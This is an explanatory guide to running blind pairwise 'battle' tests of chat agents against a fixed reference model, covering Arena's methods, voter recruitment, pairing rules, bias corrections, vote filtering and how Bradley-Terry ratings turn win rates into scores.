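# Blind battles between chat agents and a reference model: how to run them and read the results

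## What a battle test is

A battle test evaluates chat agents by the preferences of the people who use them. A person writes a request, two agents answer it, and the person votes for the better answer without knowing which agent wrote it. Each such comparison is a battle, and a test consists of many battles, often thousands, with requests and votes from many people. The method became widely known through Arena, a public website that ranks hundreds of models by its visitors' votes, but a company can also run one with its own users and only a few agents.

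Here, a chat agent is a language model together with its system prompt (standing instructions from the operator, which users normally do not see), its settings and any tools it can call, such as web search. Changing any of these makes it a different agent for the test. For example, on 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 1,503 points with a setting labelled "High" and at 1,496 without it.

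Organisers often want to compare an agent with a standard they already understand, such as the assistant they currently run. To do this, they enter that standard in the test as a reference model and keep it fixed until the test ends. Keeping it fixed takes some care, because one product name can cover several versions. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that founded Arena, split the single entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 into two, GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613.

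### One battle from the user's side

Suppose a visitor to Arena wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The visitor types the request into an empty text box, with no suggested questions, and two answers appear side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". One is a firm letter of four paragraphs. The other is shorter and comes with a list of documents to attach. If the choice is still unclear, the visitor can send a follow-up message. Conversations are usually short, with an average of 1.3 turns in the January 2024 data that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes.

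The visitor then chooses one of four buttons. Two pick a winner, A or B, and a vote for either is called a decisive vote. "Tie" means that neither answer is better, and "both are bad" means that neither is acceptable. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler battle in which the user either picks a winner or declares a draw. The separate button for two bad answers is useful because, without it, a tie between two good letters and a tie between two useless ones would look the same in the data.

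Some battle tests use different buttons. In NVIDIA's version for comparing models' answers about driving videos, the voter can prefer an answer, strongly prefer it, call a tie, mark both as bad or skip the match. This records how strong a preference is, but voters have to agree on what "strongly" means.

After the vote, the site reveals both names and then, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws two new models for the next request. This order keeps the test blind. A voter who knew that one letter came from a famous model might favour it for that reason, so Arena's rankings exclude votes cast after the voter has seen the names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. They also exclude votes from side-by-side mode, where users pick the two models themselves. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it by naming the model or the company, so Chiang and colleagues used a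 keyword filter to remove such conversations.

### Other ways to score an agent

The usual alternative is an offline benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the organisers can score without live users. A typical one is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions scored with an answer key. Open-ended tasks have no such key, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, used GPT-4 as its judge. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) listed models' MT-Bench and MMLU scores beside ratings computed from 42,000 battle votes.

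Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by where the questions come from and what decides whether an answer is good. MMLU has fixed questions and an answer key. MT-Bench has fixed questions and a stand-in for human preference. Weekly programming contests such as Codeforces supply fresh problems with checkable solutions. Battle tests combine fresh questions with human preference, so they cover requests that nobody wrote in advance and that have no single right answer. Relying on fresh questions and human preference also makes these tests harder to repeat exactly.

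### Why people compare and do not grade

Showing each person one answer and asking for a mark out of ten can mislead, because people use marks differently. A strict voter might give agent A's letter 6 and agent B's letter 5, while a lenient voter might give them 9 and 8. Both prefer A. But if the strict voter sees only A's letter and the lenient voter sees only B's, B comes out ahead by 8 to 6.

Organisers can try to correct for differences in graders' strictness with a rubric, a written standard for what each mark means. That may work with a few trained graders. Chiang and colleagues decided against a rubric for Arena because it is hard to set a consistent one across so many people, and asked voters only to pick the better of two answers. Each voter applies the same standard to both answers, so the voter's strictness doesn't affect the choice. Differences in strictness would average out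 anyway with enough randomly assigned graders, so the main benefit of comparing is efficiency. Choosing the better answer is also easier than marking each one.

Comparing agents doesn't show how good they are in absolute terms. An agent can win most of its battles because it is excellent or because its opponents are poor. The "both are bad" button helps a little in telling these cases apart, and a reference model whose quality the organisers know from other evidence helps more.

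### Three ways to arrange the battles

When a test has more than two agents, someone has to decide which ones to pair in each battle. Suppose a team has five candidate agents, one reference model and enough traffic for 3,000 battles. The team could divide the battles in any of the following ways.

| Design | Question it answers | Battles between each agent and the reference | Battles between each pair of agents |
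|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent against the reference | How often do people prefer this agent to the standard? | 600 | 0 |
| All against all, evenly | How do all six models rank? | 200 | 200 |
| Mixture, with the reference in half of all battles | Which agent is best, and does it beat the standard? | 300 | 150 |

Playing every agent against one reference works well for deciding whether to replace an assistant already in service. If that assistant is the reference, the win rate directly measures how often voters prefer the candidate to it. New candidates can also be added later without rerunning the other battles, provided that the voters and their requests have stayed much the same. The design is weak at ranking the candidates among themselves. For example, two thirds of requests might be about writing and one third about code. On writing, people like agent B best, then agent A, then the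 reference. On code, they like A best, then the reference, then B. Agent A looks clearly stronger because it beats the reference every time, while B beats it only two times in three, but B would win two out of three battles directly against A.

An all-against-all design shows this, because A and B are compared directly. Arena uses this design, with no model serving as the standard. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a system that could place every model in a single order, take in a new model after relatively few trials, and keep working when there were too many pairs to test each one thoroughly. Their first nine models made 36 pairs. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 make 90,951 pairs, and its 9.2 million votes, spread evenly, would come to only about 100 per pair.

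Arena does not spread battles evenly across pairs of models. Zheng and colleagues first matched models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to uniform pairing for better coverage. By 2024 Chiang and colleagues were again concentrating votes on closely matched models, where the outcome is least certain. A year later LMArena, as the site was then called, was also showing new models and top-voted models more often, partly because visitors wanted to try them. When pairing is uneven, an agent's raw win rate depends on which opponents it drew. Arena therefore fits Bradley-Terry ratings, in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

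In a mixture, the organisers fix the reference model's share of battles beforehand and pair the candidates with each other in the rest. This usually suits a team that has to pick the best of several candidates and also decide whether to replace its present assistant. The drawback, as the table shows, is that each comparison gets fewer battles than it would in a design built for that comparison alone. The share depends on the team's priorities, and half is only an example.

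### How it differs from an A/B test

A/B tests are a standard way for companies that run websites and apps to compare two versions of a product. The company divides users at random, gives each group one version, and measures whether people finish a task, ask again, pay or come back the next week. No user sees both versions or has to vote. The company then compares the averages of the two groups.

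A battle and an A/B test can disagree without either being faulty. Someone who reads both letters about the boiler may notice that one leaves out the deadline for repairs and vote for the other, while someone who sees only the incomplete letter may send it without noticing the omission. Side-by-side reading can also magnify a difference in tone that would not have changed anyone's behaviour. An A/B test measures behaviour over time, so it can pick up effects that no single pair of answers contains, such as users drifting away from a slow assistant over a month. Battle votes record a preference stated at one moment, so they are not a sound basis for judging retention.

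Arena has recently moved somewhat closer to ordinary use. Since March 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. These votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May. The requests tend to be longer, harder and more focused on coding than those in normal battles. Users can choose A, choose B or skip, so every vote that counts favours one model. A separate leaderboard for agents that carry out longer tasks opened in June 2026. It uses signals such as file downloads and retries, which are closer to what an A/B test measures.

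### From paired comparison to Arena

Asking people to choose between two things is much older than language models. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed a law for turning such choices into measurements. Thurstone, a psychologist, meant it to apply both to physical sensations and to judgments of quality, such as the excellence of specimens in an educational scale. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo documented the model behind today's ratings. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), little happened in the field between Zermelo's work and the revival of the 1950s and 60s. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* singles out applications in food technology, marketing research and sport.

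Chatbot Arena brought the method to language models on a public scale. Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere launched it in late April 2023 with several openly available models, and it collected 4,700 votes in about a week. The first leaderboard ranked nine models, with the organisers' own model, Vicuna, in first place. Zheng and colleagues initially rated the models with the Elo system, which is used in chess. In December 2023, when the project had over 130,000 votes, its parent group, LMSYS, switched to the Bradley-Terry model to get steadier ratings. The project moved from LMSYS's website to its own in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026.

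In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly visitors. Its main text leaderboard is based on about a ninth as many votes. Other leaderboards cover web search, documents, programming, images, video and multi-step work. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by that June.

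### What a result literally supports

Even at this size, the results depend on who votes, what they ask and when they vote. Arena's voters are unpaid and choose whether to vote, and in January 2024, 77% of their conversations were in English. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text ranking by 7 points but the software and IT category by only 1. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

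A careful report of a battle test specifies the agents compared, the users who voted, the requests they brought and the period covered. Suppose a company collects 2,000 battles between agents A and B in June. Users choose A 900 times and B 700 times, call 250 ties, and mark both answers as bad 150 times. The company can say that the users who voted that month, on the requests they brought, preferred A's answers to B's in 56% of the battles in which they picked a winner.

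## Setting up and running the battles

The team in the earlier example has five candidate agents and enough traffic for 3,000 battles. Before anyone votes, it has to choose a reference model, find voters, and decide how to pair the agents, how to hide their names, and which votes to count.

### Choosing a reference model

If the team wants to know whether to replace its present assistant, that assistant is the natural reference. Outsiders can learn little from the result, though, because they don't know how good the assistant is. They will recognise a well-known public model, but its developer can change or withdraw it. The team can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it unchanged for years. As that model ages, however, the candidates will eventually beat it nearly every time.

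A reference model that nearly always wins or nearly always loses is a poor tool for ranking the candidates. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 requests. They then used each model in turn as the only reference and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all the pairs. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.96 when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, and 0.82 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22.

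As the reference, o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 requests, and those requests don't show which of the others is better. On average, o3 distinguished between two models on only 45% of requests, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the best reference on this measure. To detect a 55-to-45 lead between two candidates, a tester would need about 1,370 requests with o3 and about 1,010 with o3-mini. Human voters would produce different figures, but battles with a predictable result would waste their votes too.

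Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling reference model for leaderboards. They advise against ranking models through a single reference when there are three or fewer to compare, or when a natural baseline exists. A team deciding whether to replace its assistant should use the current assistant as the baseline, even if it is weak. If the team also needs to rank the candidates, it can use the mixed design.

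Sometimes a "reference" model only anchors the scoring scale. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that sets Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 points. Maverick has no special role in the battles. Fixing another model at 1,000 would shift every score by the same amount, so the gaps between models would stay the same.

### Keeping the reference fixed

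Some model names are aliases, which a company can point to a newer version without changing the name. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison reported that OpenAI had updated the model behind the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and planned to bring the improvements to a model with a date in its name in the following weeks. A test that used the alias as its reference both before and after the update would have compared agents against two different models.

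A model's settings also affect its score. Scale AI ranked three Claude models both with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. The versions with extended thinking scored 26 to 42 points lower after adjusting for loading time, length and formatting. Even the company that hosts a model can make a difference, so Arena gave separate entries to copies of the image model Seedream 4 that ran on another company's servers.

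System prompts are easier to overlook because voters never see them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of 30 April, allowed a developer to choose the system prompt for its publicly released model. A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that provision. A score earned with a special prompt reflects both the model and the prompt, so someone who uses the model without the prompt may get worse answers.

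The team should record and publish the reference model's dated version, host, system prompt, reasoning setting, token limit and tools. If another company hosts the model, the team can also send it the same twenty or so requests each week and look for sudden changes in the answers.

### Finding voters and requests

An open website can collect many votes cheaply. Arena lets visitors vote as often as they like. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. People can use it without an account, and between October 2024 and February 2026 it collected over 250,000 votes and 600,000 requests, about 89% of them in French.

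The drawback is that the organisers know little about who is voting. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, which may be why science, technology and education account for 32% of its requests. In their 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Neither platform's voters represent, say, a bank's customers well.

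Scale AI runs battles within a chat product that people are already using. In SEAL Showdown, registered users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally invites them to compare it with a hidden opponent. They can decline only before the answers appear, so nobody drops out because of the answers. Both answers appear side by side without names, and the user picks the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". After the vote, the application reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winner.

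Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account, so it can describe who they are. Their median age is 31. Of these users, 89% have a college degree and 65% write in English. Only 12% of their requests are about coding. About 60% of participants took part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the total, so a few heavy users can't decide the ranking.

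Arena's ordinary battles start both models in a new conversation, which allows a fair comparison of many models. The team's problem is closer to Scale AI's, because it wants to know what its own users prefer in the middle of their work and can invite them to vote there. However, the team has to account for the fact that one of the two models may have written the earlier replies in the conversation.

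Paid experts make sense when ordinary users can't tell a good answer from a bad one, but they are slow. LMSYS asked graduate students to judge 160 Arena battles again and check the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Experts also need to know what to check. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared pairs of AI-made deliverables blind. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, many admitted missing critical checks, such as whether key values in a spreadsheet were formulas or typed-in numbers.

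Voters can write their own requests or take them from a question bank. Developers cannot easily prepare for requests that voters write themselves, and LMArena put the share of fresh prompts at around 70% each month. Voters who write a request also know what they wanted, so they are best placed to judge the result. Arena's video leaderboards originally counted votes from other people on the chat service Discord, but since moving them to its own website, Arena has let only the author of a prompt vote.

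A question bank lets the team put the same request to every agent and every voter, which removes some luck from the comparison and shows how far voters agree. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a test of three agents that write research reports, the 17 students and industry researchers who voted also judged four fixed queries to measure their agreement. The team could likewise base the result on requests that voters choose themselves and add a few fixed ones to measure agreement.

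*KARL* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks on search agents, describes an internal app that runs several agents on the same question and shows their answers, tool calls and citations side by side. Users record a preference, and can add notes on what went wrong or send colleagues a link to the example. The app draws on PMBench, a set of 57 questions about product managers' internal notes. An optional blind mode hides the agents' names and citations until the user has voted.

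Such a tool is good for finding faults, since a colleague can explain in a note why an answer failed. It is weak evidence of what customers prefer, because colleagues may recognise the agent they helped to build. Any score should count only votes cast in blind mode. Hiding the citations removes a clue to which agent wrote the answer, but it also changes what people judge. A search agent's citations are part of its answer, and a voter who can't open them may prefer an answer that is fluent but wrong.

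### Pairing the agents

The simplest method is to draw each pair at random, with fixed chances. Large sites often depart from this to save votes. LMSYS made the chance of drawing a pair proportional to how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about it:

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had, and V is the variance of their results, which is highest when the two models are evenly matched. If two pairs have the same V, one with 25 battles is nearly eight times as likely to be picked as one with 100.

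In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, this rule needed 4,400 battles to estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 16,400 battles with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing. A team with six models can therefore keep using random pairing without losing much.

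Scale AI uses a similar rule but can't follow it exactly, because one model in each battle has to be the one the user is talking to. It first draws a pool of pairs that need more votes, then waits for a user who is talking to a model in one of those pairs. The battles are less concentrated on popular models than the conversations are, though they are still spread unevenly.

Reweighting corrects for uneven pairing by giving less weight to battles between pairs that meet often. Suppose agent A wins 80% of its battles against a weak opponent and 40% against a strong one. If it plays the weak opponent 300 times and the strong one 100 times, its raw win rate is 70%. Counting each battle with the strong opponent three times as heavily gives 60%, the same as even pairing would have produced. Arena uses such weights to fit its Bradley-Terry ratings. These weights make the scores less certain because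 some votes count for much more than others. When Arena improved its weighting in July 2025, it reported wider margins of error and expected more ties in the rankings.

The April 2026 policy sets out how Arena draws its models:

- At least one of the two models in every battle is publicly available, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Unreleased models, which developers can test there under code names, may therefore appear in up to 80%.
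- Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena can show new or leading ones more often.
- Arena can retire a model when, for example, it is no longer accessible, a newer one in the same series exists, or several developers offer cheaper and better ones. It keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.
- A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before its score appears.
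- Once the test of a public model has begun, Arena does not pause or end it, and it publishes the score at the end.

The later version of the policy keeps most of these rules, but it no longer mentions showing new or leading models more often. It refers only to adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena states that its reweighting keeps scores unbiased however it sets the chances of selection. Reweighting deals with uneven pairing, but no weighting can make up for changes in the voters or their requests from month to month.

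### Mixing the sides

Voters may favour an answer because of its position on the screen, and you can't safely assume which side they will favour. Arena found that people preferred the answer on the left in one kind of battle. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared human raters with simulated ones, the humans slightly preferred answers on the right. One group of simulated raters, choosing the best of four answers, picked the first 34% of the time and the last 15%.

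Randomly assigning the reference to the left or right keeps a preference for one side from being mistaken for a preference for the reference. If two agents are equally good and voters choose the left answer 54% of the time, each agent still wins about half its battles as long as each is on the left about half the time. Hiding the agents' names does not reduce position bias, although *KARL* says its blind mode reduces both position bias and bias from knowing the model.

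*Mind the Gap* (2026), which compared an agent's replies to support tickets with human ones, assigned the sides by hashing each ticket's identification number. A hash function turns the number into a random-looking value, and this value decided which reply became "Response A". Anyone can reproduce the assignment later and detect any change to it. In a live test, the hash should use the battle's number, because hashing the voter's number would always show each person the reference on the same side.

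### Hiding the names

Some voters try to find out which model they are talking to, and a keyword filter catches only answers that contain a listed name. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its checks with a language model that flags requests meant to reveal the model's identity, such as "What is your name?" Arena removes the flagged conversations and others associated with them. Less than 4% of votes were flagged.

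Keeping the test blind is harder for a company testing its own assistant, because regular users know how that assistant greets them, refuses requests or lays out a list. The team can ask a sample of voters, after they vote, which answer they think came from the current assistant. If they guess right much more than half the time, the test is not really blind. Removing the assistant's standard greeting may help, but rewriting its answers to disguise them would change what the team is testing.

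### Treating the agents equally

Speed can influence votes and give away a model's identity. Scale AI shows both answers as the models write them and records how long each takes to load. Voters tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the wait for careful thought. A team that wants to compare only the content can hide both answers until both are complete. If users will experience the delay in practice, the test should include it.

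Other settings can also favour some models over others. A common token limit can cut off a model that spends many of its tokens on hidden reasoning. If only one agent has web access, that will decide many battles about recent events. Even default settings have this effect. Scale AI used the raw output of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which did not consistently format their answers, and the two tended to rank lower.

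The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also matters. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses in September 2026 and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

The team should give the agents the same tools, limits and instructions as far as possible if it is comparing models, or run each one as customers would receive it if it is comparing finished products. Either approach can be fair, but mixing them makes the results hard to interpret, for example by testing a carefully tuned current assistant against candidates on default settings.

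### Battles inside ordinary chats

In 2026 Arena had two of these problems at once, in the 10% of ordinary chats that it turns into battles. On 27 February Arena (2026) told users that a battle might occasionally appear while they were chatting with a single model, and that they would return to that chat after voting. When it began counting these votes on 12 May, it said that over the following month it would also add those cast since March, which could raise models' vote counts and shift their scores slightly.

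The change brought in many more votes each day but also introduced two biases that Arena had not seen before. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. For example, if someone had been talking to a Claude model and the next two answers came from another Claude model and a Google model, the Claude model had an advantage.

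Arena kept the votes and added one term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. In simplified form, the model becomes:

log-odds that the left answer wins = (score of left model − score of right model) + a × D + b × S

D is 1 for a battle inside an ordinary chat and 0 for any other. A natural way to define S is to set it to 1 if only the left model comes from the same organisation as the earlier answers, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure estimates a, b and the scores together from the votes. If a were 0.2, the left answer would win 55% of battles between two equally good models when S is 0. The term accounts for those extra 5 percentage points, which keeps them out of the models' scores. Arena did not say how large either effect was.

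The correction for side is uncontroversial, because an answer's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality. The correction for organisation is harder to judge. Voters may have favoured the familiar organisation because its new answer matched the style of the earlier ones, which would be an artefact of the setup. But many had chosen the model they were chatting with, and may like that developer's models. The added term removes both effects. The corrected score suits a general ranking, but a company that wants to know what its present customers would choose may want to see the uncorrected score too. Scale AI faces the same issue in every battle, and its statistical model includes a term for whether a chat model was already in the conversation.

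Arena also drops the battles that users skip. Someone may skip because both answers are equally good, so the remaining votes probably make differences look somewhat larger than they are. Scale AI avoids this problem by letting people decline only before they see the answers.

### Checking the votes

Some votes carry no information about the answers. The voter may be clicking at random, sending the same message repeatedly, or not reading. LMSYS developed a test for random clicking that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. If only 5% of earlier voters preferred the second model of a pair, a new vote for it gets a value of about 0.05. The test combines these values and flags anyone whose votes are too unlikely overall. It runs at five randomly chosen points in a person's first 100 votes, so that a manipulator can't plan around it.

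The researchers tried it on 25 users hand-picked for meaningless or highly repetitive requests and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The 12 it missed behaved normally part of the time. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Any such filter can also catch a careful person with unusual tastes, so the team should look at a few flagged voters before discarding their votes.

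Repeated prompts are a larger problem by volume. Arena counts how often each prompt appears and limits the number of battles it keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5%. In July 2025 this removed around 10% of all votes. Without a limit, a popular riddle could influence the results more than thousands of people's real questions. A private test might also limit the votes per person, because one colleague could otherwise cast a tenth of them.

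Time limits can catch careless reading. For a set of 6,858 website comparisons, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. It also removed ties and pairs whose outputs were almost identical. Those rules suit a dataset for testing automatic judges, but a battle test should not copy all of them. Dropping ties makes the difference between two similar agents look larger, and a one-minute minimum is far too long for a two-line answer.

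When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the overall rankings hardly changed, but it warned of larger shifts for models with few votes. The team's test is small by comparison, so the choice of filters could well affect its result. If the team chooses filters after seeing the scores, it may end up choosing the ones that favour the agent it prefers.

### What to fix before the first vote

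The team can avoid this by writing down and dating its decisions before the test opens. The plan should cover four things in addition to the reference model and its settings.

- Outcome: which comparison decides the matter, how ties and "both are bad" count, and what lead is enough to act on. For example, the team might replace its assistant only if a candidate wins at least 55% of their battles, with both kinds of undecided vote counted as half.
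- Exclusions: which battles will not count, such as those in which an answer reveals the agent's name. The plan should also say what happens when an agent fails to answer. If those battles drop out, an unreliable agent gets a better score than it deserves, so it is usually right to count them as losses.
- Vote checks: the shortest reading time for answers of different lengths, the most votes one person can cast, and the rules for repeated requests and anomalous voters. Whoever applies them should not be able to see which agent each vote favoured. The team should also report how many votes it removed for each agent.
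- Stopping rule: a number of battles or an end date, for example 600 battles between each candidate and the reference. Stopping as soon as a candidate pulls ahead would reward lucky streaks. With ten evenly spaced checks for a lead that would arise by chance 5% of the time, two equal agents have about a 19% chance of showing a "significant" difference at one check or another.

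## Turning votes and ties into a score

Suppose agent A, one of the team's candidates, has completed 200 battles against the reference model. Voters preferred A's answer in 96 battles and the reference model's in 64. They voted for a tie in 30 and marked both answers as bad in the other 10. The team wants to combine these four counts into one number so that it can compare A with the other candidates.

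### Two win rates from the same votes

The simplest such number is A's win rate, the share of votes it wins. The team first has to decide what to do with the 40 undecided votes. If it drops them, A wins 96 of 160 decisive votes, or 60%. If it counts each as half a win for each side, A has 96 + 20 = 116 wins out of 200, or 58%.

The 60% covers only the battles in which the voter picked a winner, so it is easy to misread. Of all 200 votes, 48% went to A, 32% to the reference and 20% to neither. The 58% covers every battle and restates A's net lead over the reference. That lead is 48 − 32 = 16 percentage points, and adding half of it to an even 50% gives 58%.

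The two rates move further apart as undecided votes become more common. A candidate with 48 wins, 32 losses and 120 undecided votes would also win 60% of its decisive votes, but its win rate would be only 54% with undecided votes counted as half. A team deciding whether a new assistant is worth switching to should look at the 54%, since voters had no preference in most of the battles. The 60% is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which model does better when people can tell them apart.

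### From a win rate to a rating gap

A win rate describes one pair of agents. Bradley-Terry ratings place several agents on one scale, and this formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

The 400 comes from chess ratings and only sets the size of a point. Two agents with equal scores each win half their decisive battles. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%, or odds of ten to one. (The formula for Arena's bias corrections used natural log-odds. Multiplying those by about 174 converts them to points.)

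Turned round, the formula converts a win rate p into a gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Dropping undecided votes gives A odds of 96 to 64, or 1.5, against the reference, a gap of about 70 points. Counting each undecided vote as half a win for each side gives odds of 116 to 84, or 1.38, a gap of about 56 points. If the team fixes the reference at 1,000, the same votes give A a score of 1,070 under the first rule and 1,056 under the second. A 14-point difference between two published scores may therefore come only from different rules for ties.

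Each extra win changes the score more near the ends of the scale. Going from 120 to 122 wins in 200 decisive battles adds 7 points to an agent's lead, while going from 194 to 196 adds 72. When an agent beats the reference almost every time, two more wins can therefore move its score by more than A's whole lead. This is one more reason to prefer a middling reference. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their rankings with Arena's human ranking, o3 was again the worst reference, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32, and Qwen3 32B was the best, with 0.58.

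### Comparing agents that never met

Agent B has also battled only the reference, and it won 53% of its decisive votes. That puts it about 20 points above the reference and 50 points below A. According to the formula, A would win 57% of its decisive battles against B, although no voter has seen their answers side by side. Dividing A's odds against the reference (1.5) by B's (1.13) gives odds of 1.33 to 1, which is the same 57%. The team has to use the same tie rule for both agents, or the comparison will also reflect the difference between the rules.

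Such a prediction relies on transitivity. In its weak form, transitivity means that if people usually prefer A to the reference and the reference to B, they also usually prefer A to B. This can't determine which candidate is better here, because both beat the reference. The Bradley-Terry model makes the much stronger assumption that odds multiply along any chain of agents, so the two candidates' odds against the reference exactly determine their odds against each other. The earlier example of agents that differ on writing and code shows how this assumption can fail.

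In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes. For each pair of models with enough shared opponents, they compared the direct result with the one predicted from the pair's results against those opponents. The two agreed closely on average for unrelated models, but for related models the direct votes were more one-sided than predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models.

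They explain this with an old idea from the theory of choice. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so most listeners focus on those details and agree on which recording is better. Choosing between one of the recordings and something quite different is more a matter of taste. Voters may likewise judge two nearly identical answers by their one difference. The votes fit this explanation, but Bakshi and colleagues could not rule out others, such as differences in taste between voters.

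The effect, measured as a multiplier on the log-odds, was 1.37 between versions of one model, 1.26 between sizes of one generation and 1.12 between other models from the same laboratory. If A and B were two versions of one model, the 1.37 multiplier would turn the predicted 57% into about 60%. The error is modest, but it affects the comparison that developers often care about most, a new version against the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within about 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, however many there were. The correction hardly changes Arena's overall order, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

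A team with the resources for some direct battles between its candidates should therefore run them, especially when the candidates are related. Suppose each pair of A, B and the reference has 100 decisive battles. A beats the reference 60 times, B beats it 53 times, and A and B each win 50 of their battles against each other. Comparing A and B through the reference puts A 50 points ahead, while the direct battles put them level. A fit to all 300 votes puts A about 16 points ahead. The direct battles count for twice as much in the fit as the indirect comparison, because the indirect comparison combines the chance errors of two sets of battles. With so few votes, the disagreement could easily be due to chance. If it persisted over thousands of battles, the team should publish the direct result and stop relying on a single score per agent.

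Some apparent breaks in transitivity are harmless. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) examined groups of three texts that LLM judges had compared in pairs. In most of the inconsistent groups, the judge tied the first text with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. Two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. But a cycle, in which each text beats the next and the last beats the first, is a real contradiction that no set of scores can reproduce.

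### Why a fitted model replaced running Elo updates

The Elo system, which Chatbot Arena used at first, adjusts both ratings after every battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The prediction comes from the 400-point formula, and K sets how far one battle can move a rating. If A and the reference both start at 1,000 and K is 4, a win for A raises its rating to 1,002 and lowers the reference's to 998.

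With this method, the order of the votes affects the final score. Suppose the team enters A's 160 decisive votes one at a time, with K at 4. If all 96 wins come first, A climbs about 240 points ahead of the reference, then falls through 64 losses and finishes more than 60 points behind. If the losses come first, A finishes more than 170 points ahead. Real votes never arrive in such an extreme order, but any run of wins near the end of a test also raises the final score, by a smaller amount.

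Chess federations have good reason to weight recent games more heavily, since players improve and decline, and a player's rating can be updated after a game without recalculating all the others. LMSYS noted that neither reason applied to Chatbot Arena, because most of its models did not change and it had the full record of battles in one place. The Elo ratings had varied considerably with the order of the votes, so LMSYS had been averaging them over 1,000 random orderings. Switching to a fitted Bradley-Terry model barely changed the ranking and improved the estimates of uncertainty.

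A computer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For one pair, the best gap between the scores is the one that reproduces the observed win rate. With more agents, the fitted scores are a compromise between the results of different pairs. In the test with 300 votes, they predict that A beats the reference 57.6% of the time and beats B 52.3% of the time. Neither figure matches the votes for that pair, but together they come to 110 wins in A's 200 battles, the number it actually won. The order of the battles doesn't affect the scores.

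Each battle normally counts once, so if several people judge the same pair of answers, the team should not count their votes as separate battles. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a battle test for agents that operate computers, records the judges' consensus as the battle's single result.

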